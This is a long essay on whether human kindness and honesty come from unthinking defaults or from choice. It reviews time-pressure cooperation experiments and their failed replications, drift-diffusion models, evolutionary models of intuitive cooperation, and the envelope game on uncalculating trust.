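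If desires direct attention, as the philosopher Sinhababu argues, then being short of money should make Tom more likely to notice the bank card. But on the account Morris and colleagues tested, what comes to mind depends on what has usually been worthwhile, so his need tonight might make little difference. Both could influence what he thinks of. To test the effect of need, an experimenter could make some participants badly need money, ask everyone to list what they might do, and count the dishonest entries.

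People seem to treat what comes to mind as evidence of character. In a more recent study, *Inverse option generation*, Jane Acierno and colleagues found that people can infer someone's values from the options that occurred to them, even options they did not choose. If Tom told his neighbour that he had thought about taking her money and decided against it, she would probably trust him less with her card.

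### How often are people tempted?

We cannot learn from the experiments how often unkind options arise in daily life. The obvious way to find out is to interrupt people and ask. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) came close to doing this in *Morality in everyday life*, a study of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants' phones signalled them at five random moments a day for three days, and each time they reported whether, in the past hour, they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act.

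Of the 13,240 reports that Hofmann and colleagues collected, 28.9% mentioned at least one moral or immoral act. Moral acts appeared in 15.3% and immoral acts in 13.6%, though people reported their own good deeds more often than their own bad ones, and learned of many immoral acts through gossip and other indirect channels. At these rates, hardly anyone could go a week without a reminder that people behave badly, so the study supports Byrnes on what people know in general. It doesn't show how often they consider behaving badly themselves, because the researchers asked about acts, not temptations. If the cashier from earlier in the report returned a customer's note, she might have reported the same good deed whether or not she had thought of keeping it.

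Researchers who study self-control do ask whether people felt tempted in the first place. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, participants were prompted eight times a day for a week to report whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they tried to resist it and whether they gave in. That study was not about morality, but researchers could ask the same questions about desires to lie or steal. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* counts only a handful of studies that have used diaries or repeated prompts to examine moral behaviour.

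In such a study, people might hide a temptation or forget one that lasted half a second, and by the third day the prompts themselves might be bringing dishonest options to mind. Recording everyday conversations avoids the last problem. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* used a phone app to record snippets of the daily conversations of 542 Americans and found little moral talk. But people do not usually announce that they are thinking of cheating someone, so we can infer little about their temptations from their silence.

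### What happens once the idea arises

Byrnes accepts that some restraint is unthinking. He says he didn't decide against planning a coup that morning, just as he didn't decide against shredding his cash. He also describes a woman from a religious community who stays religious because no alternative has really occurred to her. When she moves to the city and has atheist flatmates and colleagues, she at least imagines giving up her faith. Whether she gives it up depends on how appealing she finds the idea. Byrnes therefore considers unthinking restraint fragile, and he thinks selfishness is too obvious an idea to stay out of anyone's mind for a lifetime.

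A simple calculation supports his last point. A strict cut-off, like the one that kept theft out of Tom's mind, is a simplification. More realistically, options with a low general value come to mind rarely. If Tom has a 1% chance of thinking of theft each time he collects his neighbour's cash, and the occasions are independent, the chance that he has thought of it at least once after 200 errands is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Cushman shares the worry about what would follow. He told the Harvard Gazette that treating wrong acts as impossible may help people behave well, because an act might begin to look tempting once they admitted it was possible.

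But a person who thinks of a harmful option still compares it with the alternatives. Tom chooses theft only because I gave it a value of 5 tonight. If he were fonder of his neighbour, its value might be −10, and he would drop the idea as soon as he had it. Byrnes must have thought of planning a coup when he wrote that the idea hadn't occurred to him, and he presumably did not then start planning one. So a failure of the filter matters only for people who would want to do the harmful thing if they thought of it. For everyone else, the filter saves time and perhaps some discomfort.

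So Byrnes is right that a society could not stay decent for long merely because its people did not think of being unkind. But this does not mean that people weigh up unkindness at every encounter. Tom might think of theft on his 70th errand, reject it, and not think of it again for a year. He would then be honest on almost every errand without considering theft.

### Is the filter itself a product of reward?

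If Tom learned his general values by the update rule described earlier, they summarise the rewards he has received. The girl whose parents frown when she grabs would learn a low value for grabbing, and twenty years later it would seldom occur to her to grab. Her restraint would then be an unconsidered default that she learned through reward.

This reconciles the two sides only in part. Phillips and colleagues concluded that default options are likely as well as valuable, and people can learn what is likely just by watching. If nobody Tom knew had ever taken money from a neighbour, theft might not occur to him simply because it would be so unlikely, even if he had never been punished for it or seen anyone else punished. That is close to the reader's original suggestion that people absorb kindness without any reward.

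It is also unclear what the general values contain. Phillips reports that time pressure had a smaller effect on irrational acts than on immoral ones. If people filtered out whatever tends to be bad for themselves, the effect should be larger for irrational acts, since selling a car for a lift would leave Josh far worse off than sneaking onto a bus. The comparison is rough, because the immoral acts may have been more immoral than the irrational acts were irrational. Still, it suggests that the filter reflects other people's disapproval, or concern for those who would be harmed, as well as the person's own material losses. Byrnes can accept this, since he attributes such concerns to social drives.

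An experimenter could separate reward from familiarity by teaching people a game in which players often make certain moves that lose points and seldom make others that win them. She could then change the rules so that past points no longer matter, and ask which moves come to mind. The nine experiments by Morris and colleagues give reason to expect that the winning moves would be more likely to come to mind. It is still unclear whether past reward has the same effect for lying and stealing, which most people have seen far more often than they have tried.

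## Are people kinder and more honest when they do not stop to think?

People's fast default is what they do when they have no time to deliberate, as when Tom thinks of taking his neighbour's money while she waits at the door for it. The best-known claim about this default comes from David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people who decide quickly share more. They explain this with the *social heuristics hypothesis*, a heuristic being a mental shortcut that usually works well enough. According to this hypothesis, as Horowitz and Michalaki describe it in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, cooperating becomes automatic because helping others usually benefits us in everyday life, where we can expect help in return. We then cooperate even in unusual situations where it does not benefit us, unless we stop to think and notice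 the difference.

This account explains kindness as an over-generalised habit, an explanation Byrnes rejects. Rand and colleagues agree with him that adults can tell when kindness will not benefit them, but add that adults need time to reflect to do so. In their view, a person in a hurry uses one estimate for all kinds of helping, while a person who reflects uses two.

Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, states the hypothesis in terms of game theory. People who deliberate play the game in front of them, while people who rely on intuition play its real-life counterpart, which may have many rounds. Both groups settle on a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

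The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why this matters. If the players meet once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that they will meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout brings 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Neighbours who will probably meet again therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate, and a hurried stranger in a laboratory might treat the other player as a neighbour. (Why learning or evolution would build minds that work this way is a separate question.)

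The hypothesis predicts that people who have done well by being selfish will have selfish intuitions, and that thinking will not change how selfish they are. Reflection should still lower average cooperation in a mixed group, because people with cooperative intuitions should become less cooperative.

### Ten seconds to decide

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested this with a public goods game. Four strangers get $4 each, and each decides privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others contribute all of theirs, she leaves with $10 and they leave with $6. Each dollar she contributes returns only 50 cents to her, so she always earns more by contributing nothing.

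In the simplest studies, people who decided faster gave more. That might only mean that generous people decide quickly, so the researchers also randomly assigned participants to decide within ten seconds or to wait at least ten seconds. In another study, participants first wrote about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had led to a good outcome. Participants gave more when they had to decide quickly and when they had written about intuition working well.

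Other researchers make people remember digits, or tire them with a task that requires self-control, instead of rushing them. Capraro points out weaknesses in all these methods. A player who must choose within ten seconds has usually read the instructions without a time limit, and may have made up her mind before the clock started. Remembering digits can hinder reflection but can't promote it. And if an experimenter tells people to rely on intuition, they may do what they think an intuitive person would do.

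### The people who answered late

In the original time-pressure experiments, about half of the hurried players missed the ten-second limit, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out of their analysis. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, recalculated the results of one of the experiments, which used students in a laboratory. Without the late players, the hurried group gave 15.31 percentage points more of their money than the group that waited. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 49.4% and the group that waited gave 40.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data, ran from −1.84 to 19 points, so the real effect could have been zero.

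Excluding people who miss a time limit can make hurrying seem to increase giving when it has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give $3, while the other half decide slowly and give $2, whatever their instructions. A group told to hurry and a group told to wait would then both average $2.50. But if the researchers discard everyone in the hurried group who took too long, only the quick deciders remain, and that group's average rises to $3. Almost everyone in the other group manages to wait, so its average stays at $2.50, and the hurried group appears to give 50 cents more.

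Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance, and Rand advised on the procedure. Across all participants, the hurried players gave 0.37 points less than those who waited, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance. But 65.9% of the hurried players did not decide within the time limit, and when the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rules, the hurried players gave 10.37 points more.

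Including people who ignored the instruction does dilute the effect, as defenders of the original finding can point out, but a rough calculation shows that dilution cannot explain the gap. Suppose time pressure raised giving by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who answered in time and had no effect on the rest. The whole hurried group would then have given about 0.341 × 10.37 = 3.5 points more, which lies well outside the confidence interval. An effect of up to about five points on those who answered in time would still fit, but the larger figure would fit only if pressure made the late players less generous.

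The late players also paid some attention to the clock. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds, and the other group averaged between 22 and 34. In the remaining laboratory, in India, both groups averaged more than 40 seconds. The instruction to hurry roughly halved the time people spent deciding but made no visible difference to what they gave.

In the replication, students told to think carefully still gave about 61% of their money in the average laboratory, and those among them who later showed that they understood the game gave about 62%. This result deserves more attention than the gap between the groups. These students knew that giving would cost them money, that nobody would know what they had done and that the game would not be repeated. Ten seconds or more of thinking did not remove whatever motivated them to give. A longer delay might have,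 but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reflection always favours selfishness.

### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment can miss a small effect, so researchers have also pooled the results of many. Rand's meta-analysis *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) covers 67 studies and 17,647 participants. It separates pure cooperation, which brings the player no later benefit, from strategic cooperation, which may. Under the hypothesis, thinking should reduce only pure cooperation, because people who stop to think have no reason to avoid cooperation that may benefit them. Rand found 17.3% more pure cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition, and no significant difference in strategic cooperation.

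That is the pattern he predicted, but the 17.3% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 6 percentage points of the players' money. The size of the effect also depends partly on whether people who broke the time limits are included. Bouwmeester and colleagues report that, in the studies that used time pressure, the effect was 4.3 points without them and 1.3 points with them.

A later meta-analysis pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and excluded no one. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points, a small effect that chance would not easily explain. Six of the experiments told people to rely on emotion rather than reason when choosing, and the effect in these was about 15 points. In the other 76, it was 1 point and not statistically significant. In the preregistered experiments alone, it was 0.79 points. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have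 a good chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point.

The six experiments may have found something real about emotion. Asking people to follow their feelings could make them pay attention to the other players, or make them think the experimenter hopes for generosity. But the social heuristics hypothesis is about intuition in general, so it gives no reason to expect a large effect from this instruction while time pressure or a memory task has almost none.

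Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, answered his critics with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments. He argued that they had found no effect of intuition on cooperation because they left out sequential games, in which players take turns, and that badly designed experiments hide the effect when participants break the rules or misunderstand the game. The critics had already checked both points. They still found no effect when they added sequential games, and effects were not noticeably larger in experiments where more participants followed the instructions.

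### Better clocks and newer tests

To reduce late answers, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let 935 British adults practise with the slider used to enter contributions and warned them that anyone who broke the time rule would earn nothing extra from the game. Most players then obeyed the rule, and cooperation was still higher under time pressure. The researchers also tested how well people understood the game when answering questions quickly, and concluded that misunderstanding did not explain the result. They described their finding as the first confirmation with time pressure from outside Rand's circle. None of the 12 earlier independent studies of time limits had found a positive effect.

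*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, a study published in 2021, compared players who were hurried with players who had to wait before answering. The hurried players took about 6 seconds on average, and 93.6% of them answered within ten seconds. Those who had to wait took about 28 seconds. The hurried players contributed 6.31 tokens out of 10 and the others 6.43, a difference well within chance. But players gave about 7 percentage points more when they could add tokens to a common fund than when they could leave tokens in a fund that already existed, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

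If disobedience had been hiding a strong effect, this study should have revealed it. It is still possible that hurry makes people kinder in some situations or among some groups. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased cooperation when they presented the public goods game as a competition, but not when they used the usual cooperative description. *Social dilemma cooperation*, another meta-analysis, found that promoting intuition had similar effects on men and women in cooperation games. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, promoting intuition increased giving among women but not men. It suggests that people expect women to be generous and think worse of them when they are not, so giving becomes more of a habit for women. This fits the hypothesis,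 but an equally plausible explanation could easily be found for the opposite result.

Age may matter too. Nava, Margoni and colleagues (2023), in *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, gave 382 people aged 12 to 79 four lottery tickets each and let them put some into a common fund. People in their twenties and people over 60 cooperated more under time pressure than when made to reflect. Adults between 31 and 60 gave about the same either way, and adolescents were more selfish when hurried. The adolescent result would fit a habit that takes years to form better than an inborn default of kindness, which should already be present at 15, but a habit would not explain why the effect disappears in middle age. With four age groups and two time conditions, each comparison rests on only a few dozen people, so the pattern needs replicating.

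How much people give may depend largely on what they expect others to give. Nava and colleagues asked participants how much they thought their partners had given, and the answers closely matched the participants' own contributions. Once the researchers accounted for these expectations, neither age nor time pressure made a significant difference. Participants may have adjusted their guesses afterwards to justify what they had done. But when the researchers told them that their partners usually gave little, they contributed only 61% of what they had given before. Someone who gives less when she expects less from others is responding to the situation, as we would predict if her kindness is a choice in the thin sense.

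### Why speed alone cannot reveal a default

Even if every experiment had found more kindness under time pressure, it would not follow that people start out kind and become selfish by thinking. The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options, shows why.

We can model the choice between kindness and selfishness as a marker moving along a line from 0 to *a*. If the marker reaches *a*, the person acts kindly, and if it reaches 0, she acts selfishly. It starts at a point *z* between the two and moves continually. Part of this movement is a steady drift, *v*, which reflects how strongly the considerations she is attending to favour kindness (positive *v*) or selfishness (negative *v*). The rest is random noise, because attention wanders and people judge imperfectly. A hurried person sets the two ends closer together, making *a* smaller, than someone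 with plenty of time does, so noise has more influence on which end the marker reaches.

A fast default of kindness would be a starting point nearer to the kind end. If the noise has a standard size of 1, the probability of acting kindly is

P(kind) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Someone whose considerations slightly favour selfishness (*v* = −0.3), and who starts exactly in the middle, acts kindly about 35% of the time when *a* = 2. If we hurry her, so that *a* = 1, this rises to about 43%. She has no default, but hurry makes her choices more erratic, and since she usually acts selfishly, this makes her act kindly more often. The table adds people who start 60% of the way towards kindness, and people whose considerations favour it (*v* = 0.3).

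| Considerations favour | Starting point | Kind choices, unhurried (*a* = 2) | Kind choices, hurried (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Middle | 35% | 43% |
| Selfishness | 60% towards kindness | 45% | 53% |
| Kindness | Middle | 65% | 57% |
| Kindness | 60% towards kindness | 73% | 67% |

Among people whose considerations favour selfishness, hurry adds about 7 points whether or not they have a default of kindness, so an experimenter who looked only at this increase could not tell whether they had one. People in the last row act less kindly when hurried even though they have a fast default of kindness, because hurry gives their good reasons less time to take effect. If a group contained equal numbers of people from the first and third rows, it would average 50% in both conditions, and the experimenter would report that time pressure has no effect.

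The original laboratory study may be an example of the first row. Students who waited gave 40.8%, while those who were hurried gave 49.4%. People who moved the slider at random would give 50% on average, so a mixture of selfish and careless players could produce the same rise. Nava and colleagues raise this concern about games in which the selfish move is to give nothing, because every mistake then looks like generosity.

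Response times without time pressure are no better as evidence. People decide fastest when they have a clear preference, because the marker reaches an end sooner when the pull is strong. With *a* = 2 and a start in the middle, the average decision takes about 0.76 units of time if *v* is 1 or −1, but 0.97 if it is 0.3 or −0.3. If the generous people in a group care a great deal and the selfish people only slightly prefer the money, the quick choices will mostly be kind. If selfishness becomes more profitable, the quick choices may become mostly selfish. Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr made this criticism in 2015 and showed that researchers could make either generous or selfish choices look faster by changing what was at stake, without changing anyone's instincts.

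*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a simpler possible reason for slow kindness, which is that generous people look at the other person's payoff as well as their own. A slow decision to give would then show that the giver had considered someone else, but not necessarily that she had struggled to overcome her greed.

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) applied a model of this kind to people who chose between splits of money for themselves and a stranger. Generous choices tended to be slower, and the model could explain this without a separate faculty that restrains selfish impulses. It also implied that some generous choices were mistakes, in which noise led a person to choose an option she did not really prefer. This complicates Byrnes's claim that people act on their all-things-considered desires. If the drift represents what a person most wants, she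 will sometimes choose something else, and will do so more often when she is in a hurry. His claim would still hold as a description of what people tend to do, which is enough for most purposes.

Researchers can still use the model to detect a real head start by fitting it to a person's choices and response times together. In the model's simplest form, a person who starts in the middle takes equally long, on average, over her kind and selfish choices in the same game. If she starts nearer to kindness, her kind choices are quicker. Chen and Krajbich (2018) fitted the model to small dictator games and concluded that people start from different points. Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, while a delay had the reverse effects. In the model, this happens when the details of an offer favour the choice opposite to a person's head start, as in the second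 row of the table. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes another study that used the model and found an initial bias towards cooperating, though the bias shifted towards defection after people had played with defectors.

Another way to find the starting point is to allow almost no time. As *a* approaches zero, the formula gives a probability of *z*/*a*, so the drift no longer matters and the choice depends only on where the person began. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports an attempt at this. Its experimenters thought ten seconds was long enough for some reasoning, especially after people had studied the instructions, so they put the time limit on the instructions. Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fell. The first impulse may be selfish, but a person who must read the rules of an unfamiliar game and choose a move almost at once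 may also not know which move is the kind one, and may pick whichever seems safer. The model assumes that she understands her options before the marker starts to move.

### Honesty in a hurry

Most of these experiments concern gifts. The cashier who returns a spare ten-pound note is being honest, not giving a gift, and hurrying might affect her differently from someone deciding how much to contribute to a pot. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2024), the meta-analysis that grew out of Capraro's review, therefore covers truth-telling as well as cooperation and altruism (giving something up to benefit somebody else). It also covers reciprocity, which means rewarding or punishing people for what they have done, and deontology, which here means following moral rules even when breaking them would do more good.

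Capraro concludes that intuition seems to favour a set of shortcuts connected with self-preservation, rather than making people either kind or selfish. People avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so might put themselves at risk), and dislike ending up with less than someone else. On this account, a hurried person might refuse both to take a stranger's money and to give him any of her own. Although one refusal looks kind and the other selfish, both could come from the same caution. If Capraro is right, we should not expect a single fast default for all prosocial behaviour.

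Capraro notes that the person who loses by a lie may be concrete, such as another participant, or abstract, such as the experimenter whose budget pays for it. Köbis and colleagues (2019) combined experiments on intuitive dishonesty and found that promoting intuition made people lie more when the lie harmed nobody in particular, but had no clear effect when it harmed a specific person. One possible reason is that easy money and a specific victim both come to mind quickly, and their effects roughly cancel out. The cashier, who has her victim standing in front of her, might be less honest on an insurance form, even though the sum would be larger.

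These experiments compare averages, so they don't show whether an honest person has overcome a temptation or never felt one. That was the difference between Aristotle's continent and temperate people, and between the two cashiers. Greene and Paxton (2009) looked for it with a brain scanner. They paid people to predict coin tosses and, on some tosses, let them report their own accuracy, so that anyone could cheat. If honesty requires willpower, honest people should show extra activity in brain regions associated with self-control when they pass up a chance to cheat. Greene and Paxton found no such extra activity in the people who behaved honestly, but they did find it in the dishonest group, even when its members told the truth.

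This suggests that honest people are more like the temperate cashier, at least for small sums in a laboratory. It doesn't show that they are honest by default rather than by choice. As the philosophers discussed earlier pointed out, a person may feel no temptation because of what she cares about. A scanner can also miss a brief or weak effort, so finding no signal is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

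Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) found that self-control does not always favour honesty. Participants could earn money by falsely claiming to have spotted differences between pictures. Greater activity in brain regions associated with cognitive control went with honesty among people who cheated often, but with cheating among people who were usually honest. Control seems to help people depart from their usual behaviour. The finding is a correlation, but it agrees with Chen and Krajbich's view that people start with different inclinations.

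Differences between people and situations would also help to explain why a decade of experiments on time pressure has found average effects so close to zero. If some people are quick to be kind and others quick to be selfish, and the same person is quicker to spare a visible victim than an invisible one, then "what do people do when they don't think?" has no single answer. Nobody has established that people are generally kind or honest by default when they decide quickly. This mostly doesn't affect Byrnes's claim, since he never said that people are kind because they lack time to be otherwise. The social heuristics hypothesis is easiest to defend in a weaker form, in which some people have quick cooperative habits in some situations and the effect on average behaviour is small.

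People with plenty of time to think can be more honest than self-interest would lead us to expect. Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other public places in many countries, saying they had found them in the street. The wallets were transparent and contained the owner's contact details, and some also held a modest sum of money. Employees were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained money. In the countries where the researchers also tried a much larger sum, employees were even more likely to do so.

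A receptionist with a lost wallet in her drawer has all afternoon to decide whether to return it. Cohn and colleagues suggested that employees in this position cared about the owner's loss and did not want to see themselves as thieves. Both concerns grow with the amount of money inside, because the owner of a full wallet loses more, and keeping it feels more like stealing than failing to send an email about an empty one. If employees cared only about money, they should be most tempted to keep the fullest wallet, and the amount should make no difference if they returned lost property out of routine.

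## Why would people be disposed not to weigh the costs?

Free information should never make you worse off, because you can always ignore it. A disposition not to weigh the costs of kindness therefore looks like a flaw that learning or natural selection ought to remove. It might survive because weighing costs takes time and effort, which may be worth more than avoiding the mistakes, and because other people may treat you worse if they notice you doing it.

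### When thinking costs more than it saves

Bear and Rand modelled the first reason in "Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation" (2016). Their agents face a mix of one-shot and repeated encounters. Rand (2016) explains in *The Cost of Cooperating* that an agent acting on intuition responds the same way in both. The agent can instead give up some of its payoff to stop and think, find out which kind of encounter it is in, and act accordingly.

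In a simple version of the model, let *p* be the probability that an encounter is repeated, *c* the payoff a person gives up by cooperating, *b* the benefit to the partner and *k* the payoff a person gives up by thinking. In a repeated encounter, two cooperators each get *b* − *c*, but if either defects, cooperation ends and both get roughly nothing. In a one-shot encounter, a person who cooperates loses *c* and gains nothing by it.

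Suppose that everyone else cooperates in repeated encounters. Compared with an agent that always defects, one that always cooperates gains *p*(*b* − *c*) from repeated encounters and loses (1 − *p*)*c* in one-shot ones. Cooperating is therefore the better intuition when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, or more simply, p > c/b

An intuitive cooperator that stops to think can save *c* whenever the encounter turns out to be one-shot, so thinking is worthwhile when *k* < (1 − *p*)*c*.

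If helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the person helped, cooperation is the better intuition once more than a quarter of encounters are repeated. If 60% are repeated, thinking saves an agent 0.4 on average, so the agent should think only when thinking costs less than that, perhaps because it is rested and has time to spare.

Two strategies are stable in this model. One is to cooperate by intuition, think when thinking takes little effort, and defect on discovering that the encounter is one-shot. This strategy is stable only if *p* is above *c*/*b*. The other is to defect every time without thinking. It is stable for any *p*, because an agent surrounded by defectors gains nothing by discovering that it will meet them again.

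A person who weighs the costs can also misjudge them, for instance by believing she is alone when she is not. Suppose helping costs her 1 and refusing in front of a witness costs her 10 in reputation. She should then help whenever the chance of a witness is above one in ten. *Why humans might help strangers* suggests that selection might therefore favour people who usually behave as though someone were watching.

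Byrnes expects adults to notice that circumstances differ, but in Bear and Rand's model agents do so only when the benefit outweighs the effort. The benefit of thinking, (1 − *p*)*c*, grows with the cost of being kind, *c*, so we should expect people to over-generalise about small favours, such as giving directions, and to think before making large sacrifices. Byrnes would then be right about large sacrifices, which are the cases that matter most.

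The lost wallets do not fit this pattern, because employees were more likely to contact the owner when they stood to gain more by keeping the wallet. Rand accepts that some people cooperate even when they realise that nobody will ever repay or punish them, either because of their moral values or because they expect to feel guilty otherwise. He describes this guilt as emotion hijacking deliberation. Byrnes could reply that the wish to avoid guilt is one of the person's own desires, so acting on it is not a hijacking.

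### When second thoughts are kinder

Jagau and van Veelen replied to Bear and Rand in 2017 with a more general model, in which deliberation can also favour cooperation. The simple version above can be adapted to show how. Suppose that only 20% of encounters are repeated, and that agents can give up 0.3 units of payoff to think in three encounters out of four but have no time to think in the fourth. Because *p* is now below *c*/*b*, the better intuition is to defect.

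An agent that thinks may still discover that it will meet its partner again. If it then cooperates, and the partner has also had time to think, each gets 3. The expected gain from thinking is 0.2 × 0.75 × 3 = 0.45, which is more than the agent loses by thinking. A population can therefore persist if everyone acts selfishly on impulse and cooperates only after thinking. It would break down if agents had time to think in fewer than half of their encounters, since too few partners would then cooperate to make thinking worthwhile.

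So evolutionary reasoning alone does not tell us whether people are kinder on impulse than after thinking, because that depends on how often they have dealt with people they would meet again. Most experiments cannot tell us either, because they use games in which defecting always earns a selfish player more, as *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* points out. In such games, thinking cannot reveal a selfish reason to cooperate. Rand's meta-analysis found no significant effect of intuition on strategic cooperation. We would expect this if people cooperate intuitively, but it is also consistent with a small effect in either direction.

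### The sealed envelope

People could have a reason not to think about the costs even if thinking took no effort and was always accurate. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once, and a little suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has.

Their model, the envelope game, has two players. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she would gain by defecting this time. She decides whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions and either ends the relationship or continues it. If it continues, another round follows with probability *w*.

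In this example, Ana and Ben run a market stall together. Each day that Ana is honest, they each gain 1, and after each day there is a 90% chance of another, so the relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to Ana. She could gain 4 by cheating Ben on 80% of days and 20 on the other 20%. Ben loses 10 if she cheats him. The table gives Ana's expected total under four strategies, depending on what makes Ben leave.

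| What Ana does | Ben leaves if she looks | Ben leaves only if she cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, never cheats | 10 | 10 |
| Looks, never cheats | 1 | 10 |
| Looks, cheats only when she could gain 20 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| Always cheats | 7.2 | 7.2 |

If Ben objects only to being cheated, Ana does best to look every day and cheat when the temptation is 20. Ben then loses about 4.3 on average before the partnership ends. If he instead leaves as soon as he sees her look, his expected loss is only 1.2. And if Ana knows that he will do this, she does best never to look. She would cheat if she knew that today's temptation was 20, but without looking she can go only by the average, 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2, which is less than the relationship is worth.

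Hoffman and colleagues show that this arrangement is stable when the relationship is worth at least as much as the average temptation. Looking matters only if the relationship is also worth less than the largest temptation. If it were worth 25 to Ana, she would stay honest even with the envelope open, so Ben would have no reason to mind her looking.

Ben's losses must also be large enough that a partner who cheats only on the most tempting days is worse for him than no partner. Here his average payoff with her is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 a day, so the condition holds. If he lost only 2 each time she cheated, his average payoff would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 a day, and he should stay with her despite the cheating. We should therefore expect people to mind calculation most in relationships where betrayal is rarely tempting but would be disastrous, such as marriage, and much less when buying furniture.

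Mutual distrust, in which Ana always cheats and Ben always leaves, is also stable. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, to see which arrangements might arise without anyone reasoning about them. From random starting points, the populations settled into distrust, cooperation without looking, or cooperation in which looking was tolerated, under roughly the conditions just described.

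Hoffman and colleagues' explanation differs from the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people avoid deliberating to save effort. If saving effort were the only reason, people should be no quicker to cooperate than to make other choices that usually turn out well, and others should have no reason to care how quickly they cooperate. Hoffman and colleagues instead predict that people will be especially unreflective about cooperation, and that others will trust them more for it.

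### Do people trust those who do not calculate?

People seem to judge a good deed partly by how readily someone does it. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) gave participants stories about people who returned lost wallets. According to Hoffman and colleagues, participants judged those who returned them without hesitating more favourably than those who hesitated. Hoffman and colleagues also cite research on friendship in which people took offence when a close friend immediately repaid a kindness, but not when a stranger did. Prompt repayment might suggest that the friend is keeping track of favours.

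Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people try to win trust by cooperating without weighing the cost. In one experiment, participants could check the exact cost of cooperating before deciding. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

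The evidence since then has been mixed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 experiments, testing one central result from each paper. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, even with 1,826 observations compared with the original 735. This doesn't refute the paper's other results, but it is a good reason to doubt that the effects are as large as they first appeared.

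Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, tested the whole idea more closely with 1,306 pairs of British participants. The first member of each pair had 10p and could spend some of it to help someone who had apparently been cheated. She knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and she could check the exact cost before deciding. The second member then chose how much money to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the first member decided how much to give back.

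78% of participants checked the price when the second person could not see whether they had checked, and 69% did when the second person could see. Helpers who had not checked were also more trustworthy, returning 48.7% of the money compared with 43.5% for those who had. It is less clear that they were trusted more. They received 63.4% of the second person's money, compared with 60.6% for helpers who had checked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider and statistically significant when the second person was among those who understood the game best.

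Being watched seems to have had a real but modest effect in this experiment. More than two-thirds of people looked in the envelope even when someone was watching. Perhaps they saw no harm in checking the cost of a favour worth a few pence to a stranger they would never meet. Under the model's conditions, they would often be right, since there is no valuable relationship to lose.

Engeler and Raihani ran a similar experiment in which participants could pay to punish the cheat. Again, fewer people checked the price when someone could see them do it (54%, compared with 67% when no one could). But observers did not trust punishers more for not checking, and those punishers were not clearly more trustworthy. Participants who avoided looking calculating may have misjudged the observers, or they may have felt that it generally looks bad to ask what doing the right thing will cost.

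### What might be going on in Ana's head

A strategy in the envelope game is only a rule for what to do, so the model does not explain why Ana never looks. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the model, nobody consciously chooses not to look, and feelings, heuristics and ideologies are ways of implementing a strategy. Ana may have a habit of honesty that she learned on ordinary days and never adjusted for exceptional ones. She may feel that looking would be disloyal, or be too fond of Ben to care what she could gain by cheating him. Or, contrary to the slides, she may have noticed that nobody likes a partner who is always working out what she could get away with, and calculated that she would do better to stop.

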